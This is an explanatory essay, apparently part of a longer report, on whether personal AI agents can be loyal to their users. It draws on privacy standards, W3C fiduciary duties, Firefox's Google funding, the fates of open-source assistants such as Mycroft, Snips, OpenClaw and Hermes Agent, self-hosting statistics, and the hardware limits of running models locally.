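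Earlier attempts struggled for this reason. In the late 1990s the W3C began developing P3P, a system in which sites published their privacy practices in a form that browsers could compare with the user's preferences. W3C (1998) warned that P3P "alone does not guarantee privacy or trust", and many sites later published codes that didn't match their practices. Do Not Track, a later signal that browsers could send to sites, failed because sites were free to ignore it and nearly all did. Such signals work better when the law requires businesses to honor them. California does this for a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that involved its failure to honor that signal.

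MyTerms took about eight years to become a published standard. *P7012*, a page from Customer Commons, the nonprofit that promotes the standard, dates the project's approval to December 2017, with Searls as chair of the working group. The IEEE published the standard in January 2026, and InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reported on its launch in London. The software is less developed. Curtis (2026), in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*, proposed technical rules for hosting, signing and auditing the agreements, but this was one person's draft, due to expire in November 2026. No major browser or large website appears to have adopted MyTerms so far.

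### The duties of a user agent

If a company makes the user agent, it matters what the company owes the user. In *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents*, Robin Berjon, a web standards specialist, asks what a browser would have to do to deserve the term "user agent". His answer borrows from fiduciary law, which people also use to think about loyalty in AI agents. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and internet activist, brought the idea to a wider audience in his 2024 essay *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*.

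Berjon also co-edited W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025), which the organization's members have endorsed. It gives user agents four duties:

- Protection means actively guarding the user's data, including by limiting how much the software collects and how long it keeps it.
- Discretion means taking care over how the software discloses personal data. This can include sharing some of it where appropriate.
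- Honesty means telling users what is relevant to them, at a time when they can take it in. Burying it in a legal notice doesn't count.
- Loyalty means putting the user first in all situations, including ahead of the company that makes the software.

W3C calls it "self-dealing" when a user agent processes data against the user's interests and for its own benefit. Under the duty of loyalty, such behavior is disloyal even if the user also gains, because "what matters is that it potentially conflicts with that person's interest". The phone-plan agent that stood to earn a commission would be disloyal by this standard even when it picked the better plan.

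The 2026 draft on web user agents adds that users must be able to switch to another agent and take their history, passwords and other data with them. It allows a user agent to charge for its services if the price is fair and agreed in advance. Under the draft, an application that mixes its own content with outside content owes users the same duties for both if they can't easily tell the two apart. This rule would probably cover an AI assistant that blends its maker's products into results from the open web.

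These duties have little force. The W3C can't fine anyone, and it hasn't yet endorsed the 2026 draft. An earlier version relied more on competition. It said that people can switch between many free browsers, and that researchers, helped by open-source code, expose browsers that misbehave. It also acknowledged that the browser market can create conflicts of interest for browsers. The August 2026 version omits that discussion.

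### Firefox and the money from Google

Firefox is a good test of how much it helps users for software to be open and run locally. Its code is open source, it runs on the user's machine, and its maker, Mozilla, belongs to a nonprofit foundation. Yet Mozilla gets most of its money from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

Clubic's *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus*, a French news report from August 2026, cites court figures that put Google's share of Mozilla's US revenue at 85%. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. Taken literally, his figures put Google's share of Mozilla's total revenue at about 77%. Mozilla has long depended on search deals. In 2014 it reported $323 million in royalties, mostly from search. It made Yahoo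 the default search engine in the United States at the end of that year and returned to Google in 2017.

The payments became central to the US government's antitrust case against Google, which began in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. The key finding, according to American Antitrust Institute (2026), was that Google shared revenue with browser and device makers on condition that they made it their exclusive default, which closed off a substantial share of the market to rivals. Clubic puts the payments at more than $26 billion a year. Google was paying for default placement because most people don't change their browser's search engine, even though it takes only a few clicks.

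In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts but let it keep paying for default placement. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that he saw a "substantial risk of harm" to phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers if the payments stopped. Default contracts can last at most a year. The ruling covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, so Google may also pay to make its AI assistant the default on a device.

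According to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026), Mehta thought that some companies cut off from Google's money might make deals with search engines he considered worse, just to keep getting paid. In other words, he thought they might put their own income ahead of their users' search results.

Critics think the remedy changes little. *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* (Sharma, 2025) cites a passage in which the judge himself expected distributors to keep choosing Google. The Justice Department and a group of states have appealed, seeking a ban on Google's payments to distributors, and the D.C. Circuit will hear the case in January, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). Mozilla has sided with the judge on the payments, warning in August that a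 ban could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", as quoted in MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026).

It is less clear that Firefox's users have suffered. Writing for Google, Mulholland (2026) says in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that Apple and Mozilla testified that they feature Google because its search is the best. Some independent evidence supports the view that people would choose Google anyway. The California Lawyers Association notes that Mehta declined to order a "choice screen", which asks people to pick a search engine, and observed that such screens had not changed competition in Europe.

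Google's payments also don't seem to have given it influence over the rest of Firefox. The browser blocks many advertising trackers, including Google's, and supports the ad blockers that Chrome has restricted. Apple receives far more money from Google than Mozilla does, yet Safari also blocks third-party cookies.

Still, Firefox fails the W3C's strict test, because Mozilla's interests could diverge from its users' over search. Mozilla's research found that its revenue would fall sharply if it replaced Google with Microsoft's Bing, so it would struggle to afford the switch even if Bing became the better choice for users.

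Open code helps with this only up to a point. Anyone can see which search engine Firefox uses by default, change it, or publish a version with a different one. Tor Browser, a privacy-focused browser that uses Firefox's code, defaults to DuckDuckGo. But Tor Browser also relies on Gecko, Firefox's engine for turning code into pages, and Google's payments cover much of the cost of maintaining Gecko. People who reject the default still depend on the money it brings in. Open-weight AI models raise the same concern, since somebody has to pay to train the next one.

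Mozilla now wants to bring user control to AI agents. Mozilla AI's *The Future of AI is Personal* describes tools that let people choose their models and the services their agents connect to. Henry's *Personal AI Manifesto* (2026) goes further and asks for an AI "free of any conflict of interest—present or future". Mozilla started its AI company in 2023 with an initial $30 million. Most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine, so that deal probably helped pay for the tools.

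## How have open-source personal assistants fared?

Most open-source assistants have had no income like the Google payments that have kept Firefox going for years, and several of the best known ran out of money or were sold. Until about 2022, these projects were mostly voice assistants built as alternatives to Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. The agents that followed, starting with OpenClaw in late 2025, have grown much faster but are too young to have shown that they can last.

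### Mycroft, Snips and Almond

Mycroft, an American company founded in 2015, wrote an open-source voice assistant and wanted to sell a speaker to go with it. The software turned speech into text, matched the text to a "skill" (a small program for one job, such as setting a timer) and spoke the result. In 2018 the company took orders for its second speaker, the Mark II, on Kickstarter, where more than 2,000 people backed it. By December 24, 2022, according to Liliputing, the company had released 52 units to backers.

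A few weeks later the chief executive, Michael Lewis, announced that the company was shutting down in *Mycroft Winding Down Operations*, a post on the Mycroft community forum. Most of the staff had left in November, he expected to have no employees by March, and he told investors to prepare to write their stake down to zero. Halfacree, in *Mycroft Closes Its Crowdfunding Campaign with Rewards Undelivered*, quotes Lewis's last message to backers, in which he regretted the loss of a million dollars. The company had spent the money fighting a patent suit from Voice Tech Corporation. TechHQ's *Mycroft voice assistant falls foul of patent trolls* attributes the company's failure to the suit, though it also mentions trouble finding hardware partners.

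The Mark II sold for $499, so one speaker for each of 2,000 backers would have been worth about $1 million at retail. Lewis's claim that the lawsuit made the difference is therefore plausible. But the speaker was already late when the suit began in 2020, and Mycroft, a small software company trying to manufacture a device, would have been fragile even without the lawsuit.

People who did receive a Mark II fared better than the backers. In Mycroft's *Update from the CEO*, Lewis promised that the speakers would keep working even if the company shut its servers, because it had moved the processing onto the device. An employee of a partner firm, Neon AI, later reported on the Mycroft community forum (2024) that Mycroft had dissolved early that year.

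Snips, a Paris company founded in 2013, also processed speech on the device. Hobbyists could use its assistant for free and design their own commands in an online console, but much of the system was proprietary. The speaker maker Sonos bought the company in November 2019 for about $37.5 million, according to CE Pro's *Sonos Acquires AI Voice Platform Snips for $37.5M*. That was about twice the $18.5 million invested in Snips but less than its $50 million valuation two years earlier, according to The Blockchain (2019).

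Hobbyists fared worse. In the month of the sale, Snips announced that it would close the console, and Home Assistant's *Sonos shutting down local voice option Snips* (2019) explains that without it nobody could change an installed assistant. The console and the free platform closed in early 2020. Existing devices still worked, as the home-automation project ioBroker told its users, but hobbyists could no longer change their private, local assistants because the console had always belonged to the company. The technology survives in Sonos Voice Control, according to ABI Research's *Sonos Bets on Loosening Amazon and Google’s Smart Home Voice Control Grip*.

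Almond came from Monica Lam's lab at Stanford, which worried about the same conflict of interest that people now raise about agents. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, explains that Amazon and Google controlled the main voice assistants and could favor their own products over rivals'. Lam told the institute that her team saw itself as "the new Firefox", a platform that didn't depend on a giant company.

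Almond could play songs and podcasts, recommend restaurants and control household devices. Lam told Picovoice, which sells voice software, that data from those devices stayed in the house. In November 2021 the lab renamed Almond as Genie, and *Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond Renamed Genie* (2021) connects the new name to talk of a commercial product. A month later, Home Assistant's *Demo* (2021) showed Genie running on a Baidu speaker with modified software and on a tiny Raspberry Pi computer. Grants and sponsors were funding work to get Genie ready for general use, but it doesn't seem to have got there. The lab later turned to language models, including work on STORM, which drafts Wikipedia-style articles.

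### The voice assistant that lasted

Home Assistant is free software that runs on a small computer at home and controls lights, heating and other devices from many manufacturers. On November 20, 2019, the day Sonos announced its purchase of Snips, Home Assistant's *Almond & Ada* (2019) introduced a voice service that used Almond to interpret commands. The project argued that a home's central system should keep its data local and that innovation could not be left to a single company. After it lost Snips and Genie progressed slowly, Home Assistant developed its own assistant.

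It did this with help from Rhasspy, an offline voice assistant that Michael Hansen wrote largely as a hobby. The user lists the sentences Rhasspy should understand, such as "turn on the kitchen light", and it prepares a speech recognizer for just those sentences. A cheap computer can handle this because choosing between two hundred known sentences is far easier than transcribing anything a person might say. Hansen worked for Mycroft for a time. In late 2022 he joined Nabu Casa, the company Home Assistant's founders had set up to fund its development, and Home Assistant declared 2023 its "year of the voice".

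Assist, the voice assistant in Home Assistant, matches spoken commands to the devices in the house. Users can send more open-ended requests to a local or hosted language model. Speech recognition was the main difficulty at first. In 2023 a Raspberry Pi 4 took about eight seconds to transcribe a command locally with a general recognizer, so the project later added an option that recognizes only a fixed list of phrases, much as Rhasspy had done. In December 2024 Home Assistant began selling a small voice device for $59.

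Nabu Casa earns its money from a subscription of about $6.50 a month that gives users remote access to their home system and faster speech processing in the cloud. A Swiss nonprofit, the Open Home Foundation, has owned Home Assistant since 2024. The foundation estimated in 2025 that about two million households used Home Assistant. Many of those households never talk to it.

### Open Assistant and the cost of serving everyone

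LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets for training AI, tried to build an alternative to ChatGPT rather than to Alexa. Its Open Assistant project had volunteers write questions and answers and rate one another's answers, then trained models on the results. LLM Reference's *Open-Assistant Models by Laion* reports more than 13,000 volunteers and over 600,000 contributions. One of the models was based on Pythia-12B, a fully open model from EleutherAI, according to European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant*. The project produced a website chatbot that took no actions for its users.

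Open Assistant began in January 2023 and ended that October. The programmer Simon Willison, in *YouTube: OpenAssistant is Completed*, summarizes a video in which its founder, Yannic Kilcher, explained why. Kilcher considered the project a success because other teams had trained models on its data, but running the servers and organizing the moderators had become more work than the team could justify. A notice that Open Assistant still displays describes the project as "completed" and points to the final dataset.

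Every person who chatted with Open Assistant added to LAION's costs, and none of them paid. A user on the project's GitHub page argued that any software people can't run locally can be captured by whoever can afford the servers. LAION didn't capture Open Assistant, but the user was right that an open license couldn't keep the website running.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw passes those costs on to its users. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier sold a document-software company, says he built the first version in an hour. The first entry in its code history is dated November 25, 2025 (Willison, 2026). The program was called Clawd, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot, before becoming OpenClaw.

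OpenClaw is built around a gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's machine and connects the user's chat apps, a language model and the agent's tools. In one example from OpenClaw, a man's brother messages him to ask which iPad he bought for their father, and the man tells his agent to find out and reply. The gateway runs the usual loop of model and tools, searching his email for the receipt and then sending his brother the answer. The man could have typed his request into WhatsApp or Telegram on his phone while the gateway ran on a computer at home.

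The user chooses the model and can change it without losing the agent's memory, because the gateway stores that on its own disk. Suppliers can still change what a model costs to use. In *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a writer for the Spanish technology site Xataka recalls that users could run the agent on AI subscriptions they already paid for, until Anthropic barred the use of Claude subscriptions. The set-up in version 2.0 checks for Claude subscriptions again.

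Version 2.0 came out in August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a release. The project had previously released a new version about every two days. Version 2.0 drew on 933 contributors and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. The developers set out to simplify installation, which used to require difficult work on the command line. They also rebuilt the browser app and added cloud sessions that several people can share. InfoQ (2026) reports that Steinberger liked these sessions so much that he wrote "Local harnesses feel like relics of the past now", a harness being the agent software around a model. He was talking about programmers who work together, and a household has different needs, but the remark is still striking because he created the best-known local agent.

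### Who governs and pays for OpenClaw

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. He said one reason was OpenAI's promise to let him spend time on OpenClaw, which the company already sponsored (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the program would move to a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support (Mathew, *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation*).

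That foundation is now an American nonprofit with a paid staff. According to OpenClaw, the foundation's largest donor is the University of Michigan, and its other major donors are OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. Tencent and Red Hat pay some of their own employees to work on the code, and Red Hat has also become a sponsor of the foundation (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*). The foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral between model makers.

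Its neutrality is open to question, because Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI. OpenAI also wrote the first version of OpenClaw Enterprise, an edition for companies, before handing it to the foundation, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*. OpenAI also sells Dots, which competes with OpenClaw for the same users. In an interview with the Austrian magazine trend, *Chancen der KI* (2026), Steinberger said that his personal agent, Dots, had warned him that morning of a clash in his calendar.

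There is no sign that any of this has made OpenClaw favor OpenAI's models. Version 2.0 works with OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions and with local models, and the enterprise edition lets companies replace both the model and the agent software. OpenClaw's license lets anyone copy and alter the code, so if a sponsor made the program worse, users could switch to a better copy. A sponsor could do more harm by losing interest, since the project would then have to find other money for salaries.

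### Hermes Agent

The main open-source rival is Hermes Agent, from the American company Nous Research. Product Hunt's *Nous Research* dates its launch to February 26, 2026, and its desktop version to June. Hermes also connects to chat apps, keeps a lasting memory, and writes a skill for next time when it works out how to do a task. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* lists it as free under the same permissive license as OpenClaw. It can run on a rented server for $5 a month, plus the cost of the model.

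Nous has taken venture capital, raising $90 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, according to Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026). Its revenue was running at about $36 million a year in mid-September, and it plans a version for businesses.

The Xataka writer found OpenClaw unreliable and has moved to Hermes, but he has had a self-hosted agent ever since he first tried OpenClaw. This is one enthusiast's experience, but he was able to switch to another agent, which Snips users never could.

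### How many people use them?

The largest figures reported for OpenClaw are weak evidence of how much it is used. The OpenClaw foundation claims 4.5 million new "claws" a week without defining a claw. Ten weeks at that rate would produce 45 million, so the figure probably includes temporary agents and test copies. In March the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed 1.5 million weekly downloads from npm, a public library of software packages, but only 4,425 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, a tool popular with Mac users. Homebrew is only one way to install OpenClaw, and npm's count includes repeat downloads by automated systems.

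Tokens processed are a better measure because they show that an agent did some work. Amplifying's *Nous Research* ranks Hermes first among coding apps by tokens on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models. Nous itself estimates that Hermes accounts for about 2.5% of the world's token use. But token totals don't measure the number of users either. Steinberger used about $10 million worth of tokens in September 2026, as much as half a million people would pay for a $20 monthly subscription.

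The foundation itself says that few organizations use always-on agents and that many IT departments ban programs like OpenClaw. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the households that use such agents.

### Which old problems remain

| Project | Where it ran | Who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycroft | Speaker or computer at home | Investors, Kickstarter backers, device sales | Company dissolved in early 2024 |
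| Snips | The user's device | Investors | Sold to Sonos in 2019; free platform closed |
| Almond/Genie | A home server | Grants and sponsors | No mass product |
| Rhasspy | A home computer | Mostly its author's own time | Its author took the work to Home Assistant |
| Home Assistant's Assist | A home computer, with optional cloud speech | Subscribers | Active |
| Open Assistant | The project's servers | Volunteers and donated computing | Ended in October 2023 |
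| OpenClaw | The user's machine; the model may be hosted | Donors and companies | Active |
| Hermes Agent | The user's machine or a rented server | Investors and customers | Active |

Language models have largely solved the problem of understanding requests. Earlier assistants had to match each sentence to a prepared command, while a language model can handle almost any wording. Chat apps also remove much of the need for speech recognition, because people can type.

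People use OpenClaw through a chat app, so they also don't need a special speaker. Mycroft had to design and ship a device, whereas OpenClaw can run on an old Android phone. The expense has moved to the model. A Xataka writer got the software for free but had to pay for the tokens.

Connecting to other services is easier than it was for Mycroft, which needed a developer to write each skill. An agent can now often use a website or write its own skill. Services can still refuse access, whatever model the agent uses.

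Language models have not protected open-source assistants from lawsuits, or from companies that buy a project or hire its founder. Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella both courted OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, before he chose OpenAI. Mycroft's founder, Joshua Montgomery, stepped down as chief executive in 2020 and left two years later, and the company found no one to rescue it. OpenClaw has many more contributors, though one company provides much of its support.

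Only Home Assistant has a long record, so any lesson about survival rests on one case. Unlike the projects that shut down, it has a steady income from its users, through monthly subscriptions. Its voice assistant's narrow scope and its nonprofit ownership don't explain its survival by themselves, because Snips was also narrow and a nonprofit also ran Open Assistant. Home Assistant was already useful to subscribers before it had a voice assistant, so voice could be slow and limited for a few years without threatening the whole project.

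OpenClaw has a foundation but says it isn't selling anything, so it relies on donors. Nous has customers, but it also has investors who paid about forty times its yearly revenue and will expect a return. If growth disappoints, they may want a sale like the one Snips's investors accepted. Hermes users would at least have code they could keep changing.

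## Would ordinary people run their own agent?

Counts of self-hosted agents are unreliable, but researchers have measured how many people run other services for themselves. In *Towards Privacy and Security in Private Clouds*, Gröber, Lenau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 Americans, matching the census by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked which programs people used and whether they had set any up on a server, at home or rented. They classed 124 people as self-hosters, or 8.4% after weighting. They treat this as an upper limit because the sample included only people who take surveys online.

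Half of the self-hosters whose tools the researchers could tally ran a website, usually with WordPress. About 23% ran a smart-home system, 20% a chat or voice server, 18% file storage and 16% a password manager. If that split holds for all self-hosters, about 4% of Americans host a website and between 1% and 2% host each of the other services. An agent that reads someone's mail is more like a password manager than a website, because it holds private data. Self-hosting is also more common among men (14%) than women (3%).

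These numbers are less reliable than they look. When the researchers later defined self-hosting and asked people directly, a quarter of those they had classed as non-hosters said they self-hosted.

Email gives a longer record. Anyone who owns a domain, such as example.com, can run its mail server. A public entry called an MX record names the server that receives the domain's mail. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026), who does this work at a direct-marketing company, checked these records for the million most popular domains. Among those with mail, the share running their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. The 2016 figure comes from a different list of popular sites, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

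Both figures are probably too high, because a server's name can mislead. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gsipartners.com, whose mail record names a server under its own domain although Google runs the machine. The researchers therefore also checked how each server identified itself when another computer connected to it. By this stricter test, self-hosting fell from 11.7% of popular domains in 2017 to 7.9% in 2021. In a random sample of 580,537 .com domains, only 1,836 (0.3%) hosted their own mail. Most people don't own a domain, so the share of people who run a mail server must be even smaller.

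Mastodon is a social network made up of separately run servers that exchange posts. In late August, mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026) listed 3.4 million accounts on mastodon.social, the server that Mastodon's own developers run, and about 123,000 servers known to it. Even if each of those servers had a different operator and no other users, fewer than 4% of account holders would run one. This is only a rough guide because many of the accounts, and probably many of the servers, are dormant.

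### What a set-up guide asks for

TechRadar's guide to self-hosting OpenClaw shows what ordinary people would have to do to run an agent. The writer had done it at home and promised to show how easy it was. Before starting, readers need a Linux machine with administrator rights and a recent version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. The guide then has at least five steps.

| Step | What the reader does | Commands to type | What it helps to know |
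|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installs OpenClaw, then uses a set-up wizard to choose a model and paste in an API key | 2 | How to use a terminal, and how to get a key from a model vendor |
| 2 | Edits a settings file so that other programs can connect to OpenClaw | 1 | How to edit a format in which a missing bracket causes an error |
| 3 | Starts the gateway and checks that it is running | 2 | What a background program and a network port are |
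| 4 | Installs Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, and uses it to run a browser interface | 9 | How Linux checks and installs software |
| 5 | Creates an administrator account in the browser and connects the interface to the agent | None | Why a program inside a container can't reach the agent at the usual local address |

That makes fourteen commands, but steps 2, 4 and 5 only add a nicer interface, so someone happy without it could have an agent running after steps 1 and 3. A reader can also copy the commands without understanding them, as long as none of them fails.

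### Why so few people do it

People who self-host an agent have to put in work before they benefit. Suppose the agent takes three hours to set up and half an hour a month to maintain, a total of nine hours in the first year. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, those hours are worth $180. In the earlier phone-plan example, steering cost the user $30 a year, so a self-hosted agent would have to prevent six such losses in its first year to break even, not counting the cost of the model.

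The user wouldn't see those savings either, since people aren't notified of bad purchases they avoided. The benefits of privacy are just as hard to see. In a follow-up survey of 589 people, Gröber and colleagues compared self-hosters with similar people who didn't self-host, and found no evidence that they differed in concern about privacy or security. Self-hosters were more likely to have administration skills, a background in IT and an interest in technology, and to see themselves as "makers". Some may have gained the skills by self-hosting, so the survey can't show that a lack of skill stops people.

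*To Cloud or not to Cloud* (Gröber, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 994 users of Nextcloud, a self-hosted alternative to services such as Dropbox, and found privacy and independence among their main motives. This earlier result seems to conflict with the one above, but both can be true. Privacy may be why people with the skills choose to self-host, even if equally worried people without the skills don't.

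Interviews with 41 of the users in the Nextcloud study also show that upkeep varied after set-up. Some updated on a schedule, while others updated when they remembered or hardly at all. One user, a humanities teacher who refused on political grounds to use big companies' services, said he kept his server going "on a wing and a prayer" and that networking defeated him.

People who host their own software have no helpline. In a study of people who run the file-sharing software Nextcloud, 87% of those who ran it for personal use did so alone, and they searched online forums when they got stuck. A German defence lawyer who wanted to keep clients' files off commercial clouds relied on help from a client accused of computer crimes, and had to give him deep access to the firm's systems. The researchers recruited through Nextcloud's newsletter, so they probably missed people who had given up.

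The alternative requires almost no effort, because Meta and Google can offer an agent to people who already have accounts with them. Most people don't even change their browser's default search engine, which takes much less work than running fourteen commands.

### Do people refuse to run servers, or only to look after them?

Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging app Signal, wrote in *My first impressions of web3* (2022) that "people don't want to run their own servers, and never will." The essay is about attempts to rebuild the web on blockchains (shared public ledgers that no single company keeps). He observes that even companies that write software full time don't want to run their own servers. The early web was built on the assumption that everyone would, and the companies that offered to do it for people became today's platforms.

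He adds that a platform can improve faster than a shared standard. Email was still unencrypted after more than thirty years, while WhatsApp went from no encryption to full end-to-end encryption in one year. Self-hosted software that depends on shared standards will therefore tend to fall behind.

The programmer André Staltz objected in a reply titled *Some people want to run their own servers*. The American survey supports him, but its figure of a few percent of the population is also consistent with what Marlinspike says about everyone else.

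In *Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers"*, Olivier Forget, a developer of self-hosted software, describes a relative who played music at a family holiday from a storage box at home in another state. The relative was running a server without being a hobbyist. People buy these boxes because they have many large files, and cloud storage is slow and expensive for them. Forget concludes that a home server can succeed if it meets a real need, works with the services people already use, and is about as easy to set up as a phone.

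Email fails his second condition. Packages that install a complete mail server already exist, but Gmail often treats mail from home servers as spam. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, made the same complaint in a comment on Berezin's article. Banks and shops could likewise block a user's own agent, however easy it was to install.

A participant in *Web3*, a discussion on the Spritely Institute's forum, says that people will gladly run servers but don't want to administer them. The distinction matters more for agents than for earlier software, because an agent could do some of the administration itself, such as installing updates and explaining error messages in plain language. Kapoor and colleagues also think this moment may differ from earlier attempts at decentralization, which were open mainly to people with technical skills. But an agent that has crashed can't repair itself,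 and one with permission to change its own machine can do more damage by mistake. Self-maintenance may lead more people to run agents at home, but nobody has measured how many more.

### What easier products change

OpenClaw already installs with one command, and its wizard handles much of the configuration. It also has phone apps, though TechRadar reported that their first reviews made "tough reading". Users still have to choose a model and either pay its vendor or buy a computer powerful enough to run it.

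Ready-made devices go further by coming with the software installed. Home Assistant sells one, and Forget hopes to do the same one day for his own product, Dropserver, but he expects most of his users to choose cloud hosting. Home Assistant combines the two approaches by selling a hub for the house and a subscription for remote access, which is hard for a beginner to set up safely alone.

Hermes Agent can run on a rented server, which removes the need for a machine at home but leaves the user to handle updates. With full hosting, a company would install the agent, update it, back it up and answer questions, which would deal with nearly everything that puts people off.

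WordPress use suggests that many people would take that offer. In the American survey, about 20% of people who hosted nothing themselves used WordPress, while at most about 4% of the population ran their own copy. So at least four times as many people used this open-source program on someone else's system as on their own.

### When a company hosts the open agent

A hosting company would be a new intermediary with interests of its own. Even if the agent's code were entirely open, the company could edit the agent's standing instructions, choose its search service and accept the $50 commission in the phone-plan example.

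Even a host that takes no commissions has a conflict of interest, because it can profit from serving its customers less well. For example, a host might charge $20 a month and spend $12 per customer on a strong model. If it switched to a weaker model that costs $4, its margin would double from $8 to $16, and customers might notice only that their agent makes a few more mistakes.

Hosts can also get into disputes with the people who supply the software. In September 2024 Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress whose company Automattic sells WordPress hosting, cut off a rival host, WP Engine, from the site that distributes WordPress updates and plug-ins. Although WordPress is open source, WP Engine's customers depended on both companies, and for a time they couldn't update their plug-ins in the usual way. A federal judge ordered the access restored that December.

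Customers of a hosted open agent would keep some real protections:

- They could leave. OpenClaw's license lets anyone run the same program, so another host or a skilled relative could take over.
- They could take the agent's memory with them, provided the host lets them download the files, which another copy of OpenClaw can read.
- They, or more likely somebody with the skills, could read the published code and look for anything suspicious.

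People who let a host run their agent would lose sole possession of their memory files and passwords, and deleting an account wouldn't prove that the host had deleted its copies. They could no longer check what is running, because published code doesn't show whether the host has altered its own version. The host would also decide when to update the agent and which defaults to change.

Marlinspike explains why the right to leave is weaker than it sounds. He created an NFT, a blockchain token that records who owns a digital item, and listed it on the marketplace OpenSea. When OpenSea removed it, it also vanished from his wallet app, which got its list of his NFTs from OpenSea, even though the blockchain still held the record and he still held the keys. In theory people could switch to another marketplace, but OpenSea had added features that the shared standard lacked, such as its own way of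 paying royalties to artists, and other people's apps relied on OpenSea.

A company that succeeds at hosting agents could end up in the same position. If it negotiated direct connections with banks and shops, a customer who left would take the memory files but lose the connections. Customers would also have to notice a problem before leaving, and few would notice a loss of $30 a year.

### Can small firms offer what people won't build?

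Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies, not users, to build most agent advocates, which could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Low rates of self-hosting therefore don't refute their proposal, but its success depends on what happens to those small companies.

Email is a discouraging precedent. Its standards are open, and the owner of a domain can change mail providers without changing addresses, so leaving is easier than it would be with most agents. Yet by Berezin's count, Google and Microsoft now receive the mail for 38.6% of popular domains that have it, and the next named provider handles 1.9%. According to UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?*, more than a quarter of domains that stopped hosting their own mail moved to Google or Microsoft. GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, handled mail for 29% of smaller domains.

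Kapoor and colleagues see the same pattern with DuckDuckGo and the browser Brave, which they say are at a disadvantage simply because leaving a platform takes effort. They hope agents will reduce that effort by handling the move to a new service, though the service the user most needs to leave might be the agent itself.

Small firms don't have to win most of the market, however. Berezin found more than 36,000 mail servers whose names matched no known provider, many of them run by regional hosting companies or by people hosting their own mail. If a similar minority of agent hosts survives, people who care about loyalty will have an alternative to the big firms. Skilled relatives could run agents for some of the others. The Nextcloud interviews describe people who look after files for family and friends, and *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*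 (Frey and Sumner, 2018) describes amateurs who run game servers for whole communities. The main administrator there supplies the time and money. An agent's administrator could also read everyone's mail, which would require a lot of trust even within a family.

People who choose a small host still need a way to tell whether it will still be loyal in two years. Kapoor and colleagues suggest credentials that could certify an agent's fiduciary duty to its user. Marlinspike would instead use cryptography to let people check a company's servers without running their own. This is close to Gwern's plan to run agents on tamper-proof machines in a data center, and it would address the worry that a host has altered the code. But it wouldn't stop a host from openly moving its customers to the $4 model.

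## How capable is an agent that runs on a person's own hardware?

People who don't want to depend on a platform or a hosting company have to run the model on their own hardware along with the agent software. Their agent can be only as good as the best model their machine can hold and run at a bearable speed. Simple arithmetic gives both the largest model a machine can hold and how fast it can run a given model.

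### What fits on a phone, a laptop or a graphics card

The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 31 billion parameters needs 62 GB, more than the 32 GB on the largest gaming cards. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 31 × 4 ÷ 8 = 15.5 GB, but a model with a trillion parameters still needs 500 GB.

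Rounding a model's weights reduces its accuracy, usually a little at 4 bits and much more below that. Published test scores mostly come from copies run on company servers with less rounding, so a copy run at home may do slightly worse than those scores.

The machine also needs working memory, because the software stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. The amount per token depends on the model's design. At 200 kilobytes per token, which is realistic for a model of this size, 10,000 tokens take 2 GB and 80,000 take 16 GB, which would fill the rest of a 32 GB card. Agents reach that limit faster than chatbots because every web page, email and tool result is added to the conversation.

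Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its memory. To write one token, the machine has to read all the weights the model uses for that token, so the maximum tokens per second is the memory bandwidth (gigabytes read per second) divided by the gigabytes needed per token. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses a few groups for each token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but the machine reads only a small part of it per token.

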